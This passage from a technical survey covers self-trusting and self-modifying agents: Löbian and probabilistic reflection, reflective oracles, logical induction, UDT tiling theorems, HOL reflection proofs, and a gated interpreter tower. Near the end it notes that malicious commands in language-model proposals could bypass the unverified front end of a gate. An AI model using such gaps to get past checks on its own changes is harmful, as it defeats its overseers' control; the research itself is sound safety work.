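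The forum proposal *Tiling Agents* changes the logic more radically. It uses a paraconsistent logic, in which a sentence can be both true and false and a contradiction does not prove every sentence. According to its author, the agent's theory can then define truth for all its own sentences, so a parent can accept whatever its successor proves. But inferring ψ from φ and φ → ψ is not always valid in this logic. One commenter brought up procrastination and asked for which goals a proof of success would guarantee success. The question was not answered in the discussion. The author also conceded that without a further condition, such an agent would take actions that it can prove will fail.

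### Arithmetics that prove their own consistency

Dan Willard weakened the arithmetic instead. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (Willard 2011) starts from an axiom that amounts to "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this one". Adding this axiom to PA makes the theory inconsistent, so Willard looked for theories weak enough to remain consistent with it.

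His theories treat addition and multiplication as relations. They can express "x + y = z" and "x · y = z" but need not assume that such a z exists for every x and y. This limits how quickly they can prove that large numbers exist. Starting from 2, squaring n times gives a number with about 2ⁿ binary digits, while doubling n times gives one with only n + 2. Gödel's argument requires constructing codes of proofs, which are large numbers.

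What a theory can prove also depends on the kind of proof it rules out. The proofs used so far in this subject, which logicians call Hilbert-style, can use any earlier theorem as a step. A semantic tableau instead breaks a sentence's negation into parts and looks for a contradiction in every branch, without reusing theorems in this way. The known results are:

| What the theory assumes always exists | Its own consistency that some such theories can prove |
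|---|---|
| not even x + 1 | for Hilbert-style proofs |
| x + 1 and x + y | for semantic tableaux only |
| x + 1, x + y and x · y | neither, for natural theories |

Pavel Pudlák and Robert Solovay established the limit for Hilbert-style proofs, which applies as soon as x + 1 always exists. The limits depend on how a theory presents its logic. Willard (2020), in *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, warns that the meaning of "I am consistent" changes fundamentally if the theory takes "φ or not φ" as a logical axiom instead of deriving it. A tableau with excluded-middle axioms can reuse earlier results much as a Hilbert-style proof does.

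An agent could still state a good deal in such a theory. Many of Willard's theories prove every Π1 theorem of PA, once addition and multiplication are rewritten as relations. If utilities are computable fractions, the comparison of discounted utilities is a Π1 sentence, so the agent could state its target theorem and often prove it. The infinite sums and real numbers of ZFC would not be directly available. The agent could still check proofs, because the verifier is an ordinary program and the theory can confirm the result of any particular check. But the theory may be unable to prove that a program always finishes, even a simple one that multiplies its inputs.

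A theory's proof of its own consistency does not let the agent trust a successor that uses the same theory. Fallenstein's argument from consistency to trust about Π1 sentences also requires constructing a proof that some check fails, and Willard's theories are too weak to do this in general.

No argument can supply the missing trust for all Π1 sentences, because Montague's reasoning applies again, with the Π1 sentence "I am not provable" as N. The successor derivation therefore fails as it does in ZFC, and for the same reason procrastination doesn't return.

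## Probabilities and expected utility for quoted sentences

An agent can assign each sentence a probability and take the action with the highest expected utility, instead of looking for proofs. To judge its own later decisions this way, the agent has to assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) therefore treats probability as a predicate of quoted sentences, like provability, so the diagonal lemma applies to it.

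In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way for a language to describe its own probabilities. A language cannot contain its own truth predicate, but according to MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), it can contain its own "subjective probability" function. The result came out of a workshop where, according to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, participants spent a week proving that successive versions of Christiano's idea could not work.

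### Coherent probabilities

We extend the language of a theory T, such as ZFC, with a symbol P. The object-language expression P(⌜φ⌝) is meant to name the probability of φ. In the metalanguage, we write ℙ(φ) for the number the agent actually assigns to φ. The agent assigns a number to every sentence of the extended language, including sentences that contain P.

The assignment ℙ is coherent if all its values lie between 0 and 1 and it obeys three rules:

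- Every theorem of T has probability 1.
- Logically equivalent sentences have the same probability.
- ℙ(φ) = ℙ(φ ∧ ψ) + ℙ(φ ∧ ¬ψ) for all φ and ψ.

The draft omitted the second rule. Commenters on *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* noticed that without it, they could not show that "φ and ψ" and "ψ and φ" are equally probable.

A coherent assignment ℙ amounts to a weighting of the models of T, in which ℙ(φ) is the total weight of the models where φ is true. The walkthrough constructs this weighting from ℙ by going through a list of all sentences and randomly adding each sentence or its negation to T, using the probability that ℙ gives it conditional on the choices so far. The result is a complete, consistent theory that contains φ with probability ℙ(φ).

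Coherence alone does not ensure that the symbol P describes ℙ. A coherent assignment could give probability 1 to both φ and the sentence P(⌜φ⌝) = 0.

### The reflection principle

The obvious remedy is to require, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b, that

a < ℙ(φ) < b if and only if ℙ(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

No coherent assignment meets this requirement. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G for which T proves G ↔ (P(⌜G⌝) < 1). If ℙ(G) is less than 1, the requirement gives P(⌜G⌝) < 1 probability 1, so the equivalent sentence G also has probability 1. If ℙ(G) is 1, the equivalence gives P(⌜G⌝) < 1 probability 1, so by the requirement ℙ(G) is less than 1. Both cases are contradictory.

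Christiano and his co-authors kept only one direction, which is their reflection principle:

if a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

The case ℙ(G) = 1 no longer leads to a contradiction, because that derivation used the other direction. A slightly weaker form of that direction still holds: if a ≤ P(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b has any positive probability, then a ≤ ℙ(φ) ≤ b. If ℙ(φ) were less than a, for instance, the principle would give probability 1 to P(⌜φ⌝) < a, so a ≤ P(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b would have probability 0.

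*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gives the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Formally, this is a sentence H for which T proves H ↔ P(⌜H⌝) < 0.3:

1. If ℙ(H) were greater than 0.3, the agent would be certain that P(⌜H⌝) > 0.3, and so certain that H is false.
2. If ℙ(H) were less than 0.3, the agent would be certain that P(⌜H⌝) < 0.3, and so certain that H is true.
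3. Therefore ℙ(H) = 0.3.

The agent is certain that P(⌜H⌝) lies between any two fractions on either side of 0.3, such as 0.2999 and 0.3001. But it gives probability 0.3 to P(⌜H⌝) < 0.3. In 30% of the models, by weight, P(⌜H⌝) is below 0.3 by an infinitesimal amount, meaning one smaller than 1/n for every ordinary positive integer n. Like the models in which M stops, these models contain extra "numbers". The agent can therefore know its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not always exactly.

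*How to express self-referential probability* proposes a different solution, based on Saul Kripke's theory of truth. The solution gives some sentences only a range of probabilities, which can be as wide as 0 to 1. Christiano and his co-authors rejected a related approach, which leaves some sentences neither true nor false, because it would leave many ordinary statements about the system itself undefined.

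### Why such probabilities exist

The existence proof uses Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. For each coherent assignment ℙ′, let f(ℙ′) be the set of coherent assignments that describe ℙ′ correctly, in that they give probability 1 to a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b whenever a < ℙ′(φ) < b. An assignment that belongs to its own set satisfies the reflection principle. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that one exists, under these conditions:

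- The coherent assignments form a non-empty set that is closed under mixtures and limits, and is compact.
- Each f(ℙ′) is non-empty. We can take a model of T and let the symbol P stand for ℙ′.
- Each f(ℙ′) contains all mixtures of its members.
- The relation between ℙ′ and the members of f(ℙ′) survives limits.

The last condition needs the strict inequalities. If a sequence of assignments approaches ℙ′ and a < ℙ′(φ) < b, then the assignments far enough along the sequence also give φ a probability between a and b. With ≤ this could fail, because ℙ′(φ) could equal a or b, and the assignments could approach that value from outside the interval.

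The sentence H shows the idea in one dimension. Let x be the probability of H under ℙ′. Every correct description of ℙ′ gives H probability 1 if x is less than 0.3, and probability 0 if x is greater than 0.3. If x is exactly 0.3, a description that is correct to every finite precision can give H any probability from 0 to 1. A graph of the permitted values against x therefore stays at 1 until x = 0.3, drops vertically to 0, and stays there, so it meets the diagonal at 0.3. If descriptions had to be exact, H would be false at x = 0.3, and the graph would jump from 1 to 0 without meeting the diagonal.

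The proof does not give a way to calculate ℙ. It also assumes that P does not occur in T's axioms. A commenter pointed out that in ZFC this assumption prevents the agent from using P to pick out the members of a set, which could cause trouble in applications.

### The agent cannot know that it satisfies the principle

The reflection principle is a metalanguage statement about ℙ. Let R be the object-language sentence stating that P is coherent and that, for every φ, a and b, if a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b, then that fact itself has probability 1. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that an assignment satisfying the reflection principle must give R probability 0. We can prove this with the sentence G, which is equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 1:

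1. ℙ(G) = 1, since any lower value leads to a contradiction, as above.
2. Consider a model in which R and G are both true. Because G is true there, P(⌜G⌝) < 1.
3. By R, the sentence P(⌜G⌝) < 1 has probability 1 according to P. By coherence, so does the equivalent sentence G, which contradicts step 2.
4. So G is false wherever R is true. Since ℙ(G) = 1, ℙ(R) = 0.

The agent is thus certain that some part of R fails, even though ℙ satisfies the reflection principle. The researchers had hoped to give R a small positive probability and increase the agent's self-knowledge by conditioning on it repeatedly, but this result rules that out.

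### Löb's theorem fails for probable belief

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over from provability to high probability. Here, an agent is confident of φ if P(⌜φ⌝) ≥ 0.9. The counterpart of Löb's theorem would be that an agent certain of "if I am confident of φ, then φ" is also certain of φ.

The contradiction 0 = 1 is a counterexample to this. The agent gives 0 = 1 probability 0, so by the reflection principle the agent is certain that P(⌜0 = 1⌝) < 0.9. The agent is therefore also certain of the conditional "if I am confident that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", because its "if" part is false. By contrast, a consistent agent that reasons in PA cannot prove the corresponding conditional about provability, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1".

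Löb's own proof breaks down for probabilities at condition D3, under which a provable sentence is provably provable. The probabilistic version of D3 would have to be that if P(⌜φ⌝) ≥ 0.9, the agent is certain that P(⌜φ⌝) ≥ 0.9. Armstrong found it reasonable to assume at most that the agent is certain of a slightly lower bound, such as 0.8999. Repeating the twelve lines of Löb's proof with this loss shows only that φ holds if the self-referring sentence L has a probability of at least, say, 0.9001. L is about the threshold 0.9, so this does not prove that L is true.

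Proofs in T are still subject to Löb's theorem. Armstrong's observation removes one reason a probabilistic agent might be unable to trust its successors, but Demski and colleagues note that he did not prove such an agent would trust them.

### Certain that the button will be pressed

Fallenstein and Soares report Fallenstein's finding that agents using Christiano's system can also procrastinate. Suppose the agent with the button waits only if it assigns probability exactly 1 to its program pressing the button at some time, and otherwise presses it.

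Let E be the sentence "the program presses the button at some time". From the code, T proves

E ↔ P(⌜E⌝) < 1.

This is the equivalence that defined G, so ℙ(E) = 1. The agent is certain that it will press the button, so it waits at every step and never presses it. E is true only in models where P(⌜E⌝) is infinitesimally less than 1.

The agent that used ZFC pressed the button because it could not prove the corresponding sentence, which has "not provable" in place of "less than 1". Here the reflection principle makes the agent certain of a false sentence. Raising the threshold does not help because it is already 1, the highest possible value.

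The reflection principle also leaves the five-and-ten problem unsolved. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* considers a sentence K that is equivalent to P(⌜K⌝) < 0.1. K therefore has probability 0.1. Action A yields 10 if K is false and 0 if K is true, while action B yields 5. A has an expected value of 9, so the agent should take it. But an agent that conditions on its own action uses the probability of K given that it takes A. If the agent is certain to take B, that conditional probability is a ratio of two infinitesimals, which the reflection principle does not restrict. Some permitted assignments make K more than 50% likely given A. The agent then values A at less than 5 and takes B, so its certainty that it would take B is correct.

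### Reflective oracles

Reflective oracles apply the same idea to programs. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 more than half the time, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 half the time and no contradiction arises.

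With such an oracle, an agent can assign probabilities to its own actions and to those of other agents with the same oracle. It can still procrastinate. In *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, agent i must press the button if the probability that a later agent presses is less than 1, and otherwise may do anything. Let Bᵢ be a program that outputs 1 if agent i presses, and otherwise gives the output of Bᵢ₊₁:

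1. Suppose Bᵢ outputs 1 with a probability less than 1.
2. Then so does Bᵢ₊₁, because Bᵢ outputs 1 whenever Bᵢ₊₁ does.
3. Agent i must therefore press the button, so Bᵢ outputs 1 with certainty. This contradicts step 1.

So every Bᵢ must output 1 with certainty, but no agent has to press. If none does, each Bᵢ passes the question to Bᵢ₊₁ without end, and the oracle can answer 1.

An agent that predicts its own actions may also fail to trust itself. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) modifies AIXI to predict its own actions as well as its observations, using a reflective oracle. The modified agent plans only its present action and predicts its later ones. This helps a robot cleaning up a nuclear site where radiation can corrupt its choices. AIXI would keep returning to a dangerous room, each time planning to behave properly, while the modified agent can learn that it misbehaves there.

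Suppose an agent on an island wants to reach another one. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to sink instead of swim. If reaching the other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5 and drowning is worth 0, the agent will jump in only if it thinks it is more than 50% likely to swim. If it starts out less confident, it never jumps, and so never finds out that it would have swum. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough initial trust in itself acts almost optimally, but marks the theorem as broken because the agent may underestimate actions it does not take.

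### Logical induction

Neither Christiano's probabilities nor a reflective oracle can be computed. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, gives probabilities that a program can calculate and improve as it runs. It treats the current probability of φ as the market price of a share that pays 1 if φ turns out to be true. Roughly, the prices must not allow any polynomial-time trading strategy to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

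A traditional argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. As Demski and colleagues explain, the argument assumes a bookmaker who knows no more than the bettor. A bookmaker who has worked out more consequences of their shared knowledge can beat even a rational bettor. Logical induction therefore requires only that the agent not be *easy* to exploit.

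Self-reference causes little trouble in such a market. For example, the market can include, for each day, the sentence "today's price of this sentence is less than 0.3". If the prices of these sentences stayed well below 0.3, the sentences would be true and traders would profit by buying them, and if the prices stayed well above 0.3, the sentences would be false and traders would profit by selling them. The price therefore approaches 0.3 over time.

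It is harder for the agent to assign probabilities to its own future beliefs, because a sentence that lists all of tomorrow's probabilities is far longer than any sentence that has a probability today. Sam Eisenstat proposed a way to fill in the missing probabilities. Conditional on a list being correct, φ should have the probability stated in that list, and its probability today should be the average over the possible lists. If φ has probability 0.6 today and will have probability 0.8 or 0.4 tomorrow, the two lists must be equally likely. The agent can then treat further thinking as learning which list is correct. However, Eisenstat's conditions also permit an agent that is certain its probabilities will never change.

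### "I do ā" and "I do whatever my rule selects"

Demski and colleagues use probabilities to prove tiling theorems for updateless decision theory (UDT). Their basic agent, UDT 1.0, chooses an action for each observation separately:

π\*(o) = the action a with the highest value of E[u | π\*(ō) = ā].

Here u is utility, E is the expected value under the agent's initial beliefs, and π\* is the agent's actual policy. Inside the brackets, π\* is a symbol in the agent's own language, so the condition means "on observation ō, I do ā". The definition refers to itself, which a quine makes possible.

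Conditioning on "I do whatever my rule selects" can give a different value from conditioning on the selected action itself if the agent has not yet worked out what the rule selects. Suppose action 1 is worth 10 and action 2 is worth 4, and the agent is 80% sure that the rule selects action 1 and 20% sure that it selects action 2. "I do 1" is then worth 10, but "I do whatever my rule selects" is worth 0.8 · 10 + 0.2 · 4 = 8.8. If the agent already knew that the rule selects action 1, both would be worth 10.

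The rule's description contains expected utilities and a variable that ranges over actions. This variable must take its values within the agent's calculation, so Demski and colleagues mark it with a second kind of bracket to distinguish it from variables that take their values in ours.

### Three tiling theorems

A self-modifying action changes what the agent will do on some other observation. Each such action m has a harmless version m̂ that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. For example, if m is a robot altering its circuits with a soldering iron, then m̂ is the robot pretending to do so. An agent's effective policy is the policy without self-modification that leads to the same outward behaviour.

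The first theorem is that UDT 1.1, which chooses its whole policy at once, never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. It assumes Policy Fairness, meaning that policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. It would be fair, for example, to punish an agent for walking east, but not for being written in C++. The proof is immediate, since the effective version of any self-modifying policy has the same expected utility. But the Vingean principle requires an agent to trust a later self that it cannot predict, and an agent that settles every choice in advance never has to do this.

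UDT 1.0 makes its choices one at a time, which can cause coordination problems. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which one it pressed, and chooses again, knowing it is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other choice is red with probability above 2/3, the expected value of red is more than $3.33 and that of green is less, so it presses red. Such an agent would have reason to rewrite itself.

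The second theorem excludes these cases by assuming Policy Coordination, which means that if a policy is at least as good as π\* overall, each of its actions is also at least as good as the one π\* selects. Together with Policy Fairness, this implies that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. If it did at some observation, its effective policy would be equally good by Policy Fairness. By Policy Coordination, that policy's action, which does not modify the agent, would then be at least as good, contradicting the strict preference. Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying because the agent trusts itself only through a "bold and unjustifiable" assumption that its decisions are good.

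For the third theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision rule. Let o be the present observation and o′ a different one. Write V(a) for the expected utility given "I do ā on o", and V(a, a′) for the expected utility given "I do ā on o and ā′ on o′". The best pair is the pair of actions with the highest V(a, a′), where a may not be self-modifying. The assumptions are as follows:

- **Limited Self-Modification:** A self-modifying action m changes the response to exactly one other observation, o′. The action b that it forces there is not self-modifying.
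- **Fine-Grained Fairness:** V(m) = V(m̂, b). Forcing b is worth the same as pretending to, if the agent would do b anyway.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax:** Knowing only that its action on o′ will be "the o′ part of the best pair", the agent expects at least as much utility as from the best pair itself, if it chooses well on o.
- **Action Coordination:** The agent is certain that the action its rule selects on o′ is the o′ part of the best pair.
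- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure:** The agent is certain that it does whatever its rule selects.

The proof shows that V(m) is no greater than the value of the best action that leaves the agent unchanged. In the table, "Best" means the highest value over all such actions a on o.

| | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | V(m) = V(m̂, b) | Fine-Grained Fairness |
| 2 | ≤ the best V(a, b) | m̂ is one of the actions a |
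| 3 | ≤ the value of the best pair | b is one of the possible actions on o′ |
| 4 | ≤ the best value given "I do ā on o, and the o′ part of the best pair on o′" | Faith in Joint Argmax |
| 5 | = the best value given "I do ā on o, and whatever my rule selects on o′" | Action Coordination |
| 6 | = the best V(a) | Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

In lines 1 to 3 the agent considers particular actions on o′. In line 4 it replaces the action with a description, so it no longer needs to know which action it will take. In line 6 it drops the description, because conditioning on something certain changes nothing. The argument has the same purpose as the successor derivation for proof-based agents, but uses Faith in Joint Argmax instead of the soundness schema.

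### What Faith in Joint Argmax demands

Suppose the agent makes one choice now and one later, after a different observation. Each time it can take action 0 or action 1, and the pairs have these expected utilities:

| | 0 later | 1 later |
|---|---|---|
| **0 now** | 4 | 6 |
| **1 now** | 2 | 10 |

The best pair of actions is 1 now and 1 later, which is worth 10. An agent that has finished this calculation knows that "the later part of the best pair" is 1, so taking action 1 now and following the description later is worth 10, as the assumption requires.

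Now suppose the agent has not finished. It is 75% sure that the calculation will select 1 for later, and 25% sure that it will select 0. Suppose also that the result would not change its estimates in the table. Then:

- action 1 now is worth 0.75 · 10 + 0.25 · 2 = 8;
- action 0 now is worth 0.75 · 6 + 0.25 · 4 = 5.5.

The agent can expect at most 8, which is less than 10, so the assumption fails. If this agent is offered a self-modifying action that has the same effect as action 1 now and forces action 1 later, that action is worth 10 by Fine-Grained Fairness, so the agent prefers it to trusting its later self. Yet its later self would have chosen action 1 anyway, because action 1 is the better later action in both rows.

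The agent can satisfy the assumption without knowing which action it will take. If the calculation selected 0, for example, that might be evidence that the table's value for 0 was too low and that the pair was worth 10. The agent must still expect the selected action to be worth at least 10 on average. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what it is, and call the assumption almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

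They also criticize the theorem's severe limits on self-modification, though they think that some limits would remain even in a realistic theorem. For example, a learning agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself within a finite time. Their other criticism is that the proof nests expected values, so the agent has to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Christiano's system could make this rigorous, but nobody can compute its probabilities.

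An unreviewed note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, suggests weakening the assumption by letting the description in line 4 be worth up to ε less than the best pair. Lines 5 and 6 are equalities, so the agent then prefers a self-modifying action by at most ε. In the example, ε is 2, the amount the agent gains by rewriting itself. The note argues that an agent that faces the same choices repeatedly can learn their values, so the average gap shrinks to zero. This argument depends on further assumptions about learning and about how the agent's choices are related. Even if it is correct, a small average gap over many rounds does not prevent an agent from irreversibly rewriting itself in the first round.

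### From initial beliefs to better ones

UDT evaluates actions using the agent's initial beliefs, which creates another difficulty for an agent with limited time to think. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. It asks the agent for $10 if the coin lands heads, and if it lands tails, it pays the agent $100 provided the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, so an agent following UDT pays even after seeing heads. But early in logical induction the prices can be almost anything, and an agent should not be bound by commitments based on them.

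Demski and colleagues suggest that the agent should use what it has learned whenever the problem rewards doing so. Suppose the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those tosses, UDT uses them to estimate the bias and pays if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over every series of tosses the agent might have seen, UDT ignores the tosses and pays. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat its own thinking the same way, but they do not know how to define "what the agent has observed" when it learns by calculating.

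Despite these gaps, Demski wrote in 2024 that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling. He thought that probabilistic results could be strong enough with "much less suspicious-looking solutions", and that maximising expected value was a better model of an agent. He also preferred to prove that a whole system has and keeps some safety property, rather than require a proof about every action. He did not regard reflective oracles as the answer, because they let an agent look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own, so the problem of trusting an agent it cannot predict does not arise.

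He still expected reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, but he hoped to replace Löb's theorem there with a lemma by James Payor. The lemma states that if T proves □(□φ → φ) → φ, then T proves φ. It can be proved without a self-referring sentence.

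## Machine-checked proofs and programs that rewrite themselves

The proposals so far are pen-and-paper mathematics, where gaps are easy to overlook. A proof assistant exposes them by checking every definition and step. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Kumar used one to implement the inference from "φ is provable" to φ. Kumar then tried to verify a complete self-modifying agent. More recently, other researchers have built programs that rewrite parts of themselves. Some require a proof for each change, and others rely on test scores.

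### A logic formalised inside itself

Higher-order logic (HOL) is a formal logic whose quantifiers can range over functions and sets as well as individual objects. Fallenstein and Kumar worked in HOL4, a proof assistant for this logic, and used two copies of HOL. Outer HOL, the metalanguage, is the logic in which HOL4 proves theorems. Inner HOL, the object language, is the same logic described within outer HOL, with its formulas represented as data. For example, the outer expression Suc x means "the successor of x". Its quotation ⌜Suc x⌝ is a data structure containing the names "Suc" and "x" and their types.

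The aim is to prove in outer HOL that if inner HOL proves ⌜φ⌝, then φ. The argument has three steps:

1. If inner HOL proves ⌜φ⌝, then ⌜φ⌝ is true in every model of inner HOL. Kumar and colleagues had already proved this soundness theorem in HOL4.
2. In particular, ⌜φ⌝ is true in one special model, where every name has the same meaning as in outer HOL.
3. Therefore φ holds.

Most of the work went into the special model. In an arbitrary model, "Suc" might stand for some other function. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore use a function that copies each outer object into the model, sending different objects to different sets. Their program goes through a formula from its smallest parts up and proves a "certificate theorem" for each part. For Suc x, the theorem is that if the model interprets "Suc" as the copy of the successor function and "x" as the copy of x, then ⌜Suc x⌝ denotes the copy of Suc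 x. For a whole formula φ, the theorem is that ⌜φ⌝ is true in the model exactly if φ holds. The program also rebuilds the user's definitions inside the model. It consists of about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proofs.

The program proves a separate theorem for each formula φ, as we would expect from Tarski's theorem, and can do so even when φ is false. When a formula has a variable v, the program uses quasi-quotation to prove "if inner HOL proves ⌜φ(v̄)⌝, then φ(v)" for every value of v in a single theorem.

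### The assumption about large sets

Outer HOL cannot prove this principle without an extra assumption, because inner and outer HOL are the same logic and outer HOL would then prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume that some type in outer HOL has as many members as a strongly inaccessible cardinal, the same kind of infinite number that guarantees the consistency of the finite ladder. They build the special model from the members of this type, so φ must not mention the type itself.

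This assumption is stronger than necessary, but they chose it because set theorists have long studied it. They proved in HOL4 that it provides all the set theory their argument needs.

The principle is enough to verify some programs that replace themselves. One example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can install new versions of itself. Suppose it accepts a new version only if the replacement mechanism is unchanged and there is a proof that the version will not overwrite the file before the next replacement. The designers then need to show only once that every statement the mechanism's proof checker accepts is true. They can do this from outside, using the large cardinal.

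A system that may also change its replacement mechanism is harder to verify. Each new version has to come with a proof that it and everything it will later install are safe, so the proof needs the reflection principle. But inner HOL lacks the large-cardinal assumption, and adding it would require assuming a second, larger cardinal in the outer logic.

### Model polymorphism

Fallenstein and Kumar's solution is to leave the number of cardinals as a variable. Let C(t) be the assumption that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, one above another, with room for HOL's basic objects below them. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with any versions it leads to, behaves safely for t updates. The system installs v only with a proof in HOL of

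∀t (C(t) → Safe(t, v̄)).

Their program proves a reflection principle for this condition:

if HOL proves ⌜∀t (C(t) → Safe(t, v̄))⌝, then ∀t (C(t + 1) → Safe(t, v)).

The conclusion needs one more cardinal than the quoted sentence, because the extra cardinal supplies a model in which C(t) is true. The designers can now verify the first version, v₀:

1. They check v₀'s behaviour up to the first update, which gives Safe(0, v₀).
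2. Assume C(t + 1), and let v be any version that v₀ installs. There is a proof that v meets the condition.
3. By the reflection principle, Safe(t, v).
4. This holds for every v that v₀ could install. One update followed by t safe ones makes t + 1, so Safe(t + 1, v₀).
5. Therefore, for every t, if C(t), then Safe(t, v₀).

Step 5 is the condition that v₀ imposes on its successors, so v₀ can accept a copy of itself. Each use of the reflection principle adds one cardinal to the assumption, but v₀'s count of updates is also one higher than its successor's, so the two numbers stay equal. Unlike an agent on the finite ladder, v₀ has no fixed level to use up, because t is a variable in the proof.

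To conclude that v₀ is safe for any number of updates, the designers must still assume C(t) for every t. They get a model in which this holds if they add to ZFC the much stronger assumption that a Mahlo cardinal exists. A Mahlo cardinal is a strongly inaccessible cardinal with as many strongly inaccessible cardinals below it as its own size. Like parametric polymorphism, the method suits only goals of preventing something.

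Fallenstein and Kumar compare their approach with Milawa, a theorem prover that can replace its whole proof checker. Milawa requires a proof that every sentence the new checker can prove was already provable with the old one:

□_new⌜φ⌝ → □_old⌜φ⌝.

Both sides of this condition are about provability, so Löb's theorem does not block it, and any checker trivially meets it with respect to itself. A new checker that meets it may find or check proofs faster, but it cannot prove anything new. Fallenstein and Kumar suggested instead requiring a proof that the new checker is sound, which would allow new theorems but needs the assumption about large cardinals.

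### An attempt to verify a complete agent

Kumar next set out to build a self-modifying agent on top of this work. *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) describes the agent's setting, Botworld, a grid world in which robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram one another. The agent was to have the suggester-verifier architecture and be able to rewrite itself into a provably safe agent of the same kind. "Safe" might mean, for example, that a certain robot survives.

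By 2017 they had formalised Botworld in HOL4, designed the agent and proved part of its correctness. Two problems slowed them down:

- The agent has to run whatever suggester it currently has, which is a piece of code stored as data. Many programming languages have an instruction for running such code, but giving it a precise meaning and a verified implementation was still a research problem. Kumar and Fallenstein instead pasted the suggester's code into the agent's program.
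- The suggester's proofs have to be about the agent's world, so they need quoted definitions of Botworld, of the utility function and of the machinery for model polymorphism. The time their reflection program took grew faster than the number of definitions. They began a new version that takes as many definitions as possible as axioms.

They concluded that the agent looked possible but would take more effort than they had expected. Kumar estimated 4 person-years, on top of more than 25 that had already gone into the underlying tools. The Future of Life Institute's grant page of the same title lists recommended funding of $36,750. Kumar told Creighton (2019), in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, that the proof was a massive undertaking. The team had built much of the infrastructure and better understood what a prototype would take, but had not finished the theorem.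 The attempt therefore gives little evidence about whether model polymorphism would work in an agent, though it shows how much work a full proof needed with the tools of the time.

### A tower of interpreters with gates

Programming languages that let a program change how it runs have existed since the 1980s. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, explains that researchers largely gave up on them because it is hard to prove anything about what a program will do if it can rewrite the rules of its own language. She proposes requiring a proof for every such change. In her design, a proposer suggests a change and supplies evidence for it. A gate, which can be small and simple, checks the evidence against a policy, the condition each change must meet. The proposer can be a person, a search program or a language model, and nobody has to trust it.

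Her main example is a tower of interpreters, where an interpreter is a program that runs other programs. The user's program is at level 0, and each higher level holds the interpreter that runs the level below it. A program can execute code one level up, where the interpreter's rules are ordinary values that it can overwrite. Between each pair of adjacent levels is a gate, whose policy is stored at the upper level. A program at level 0 must pass the gate between levels 0 and 1 to change how level 0 runs. To change that gate's policy, it must pass the gate between levels 1 and 2, so no gate ever approves a change to its own policy. The part of the proof assistant Lean that checks the proofs is outside the tower and never changes.

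The language is a form of Lisp, in which the first item in brackets is the operation and the others are its inputs, so (+ 1 2) gives 3. The expression (2 3 4) is normally an error, because 2 is not an operation. The proposed change is a new rule for applying operations:

- if the first item is a number, multiply all the items together;
- otherwise, follow the old rule.

Amin's policy accepts only conservative extensions, which means that every call that worked before must still give the same result. The new rule meets this condition because calls that start with a number did not work before, and it passes all other calls to the old rule. Given a proof of this, the gate admits the change. From then on, (2 3 4) gives 2 · 3 · 4 = 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3.

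Another proposal is a wrapper that doubles every numerical result. It would change the value of (+ 1 2) from 3 to 6, so it is not a conservative extension. No valid proof that it is one exists, so the gate rejects the change before it takes effect.

Without this protection, a malicious change can make (+ 1 2) give 0, as Amin's related program *lean-green* shows when its gate accepts everything. To prevent such changes, the gate checks that a new rule's code has a certain shape, rather than requiring a proof with each proposal. A theorem in Lean shows that rules of this shape are conservative extensions. The gate also fixes its policy before it evaluates a proposal, since the proposal could otherwise switch to a laxer policy partway through.

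The theorem covers only the first replacement of the rule, and the program that handles proposals is unverified. That program can take proposals from the language model Claude. It processes their text with Lean before the gate checks them, so malicious commands in the text could do damage without reaching the gate.

### Certificates and target theorems

Amin's certificate and the target theorem of a proof-based agent both permit a change, but they guarantee different things. The certificate compares the program's old and new results without reference to utility or the outside world, so it is much easier to state and often easier to prove. The guarantee also accumulates, because if each of a thousand changes preserves all earlier results, the final program preserves all the original ones.

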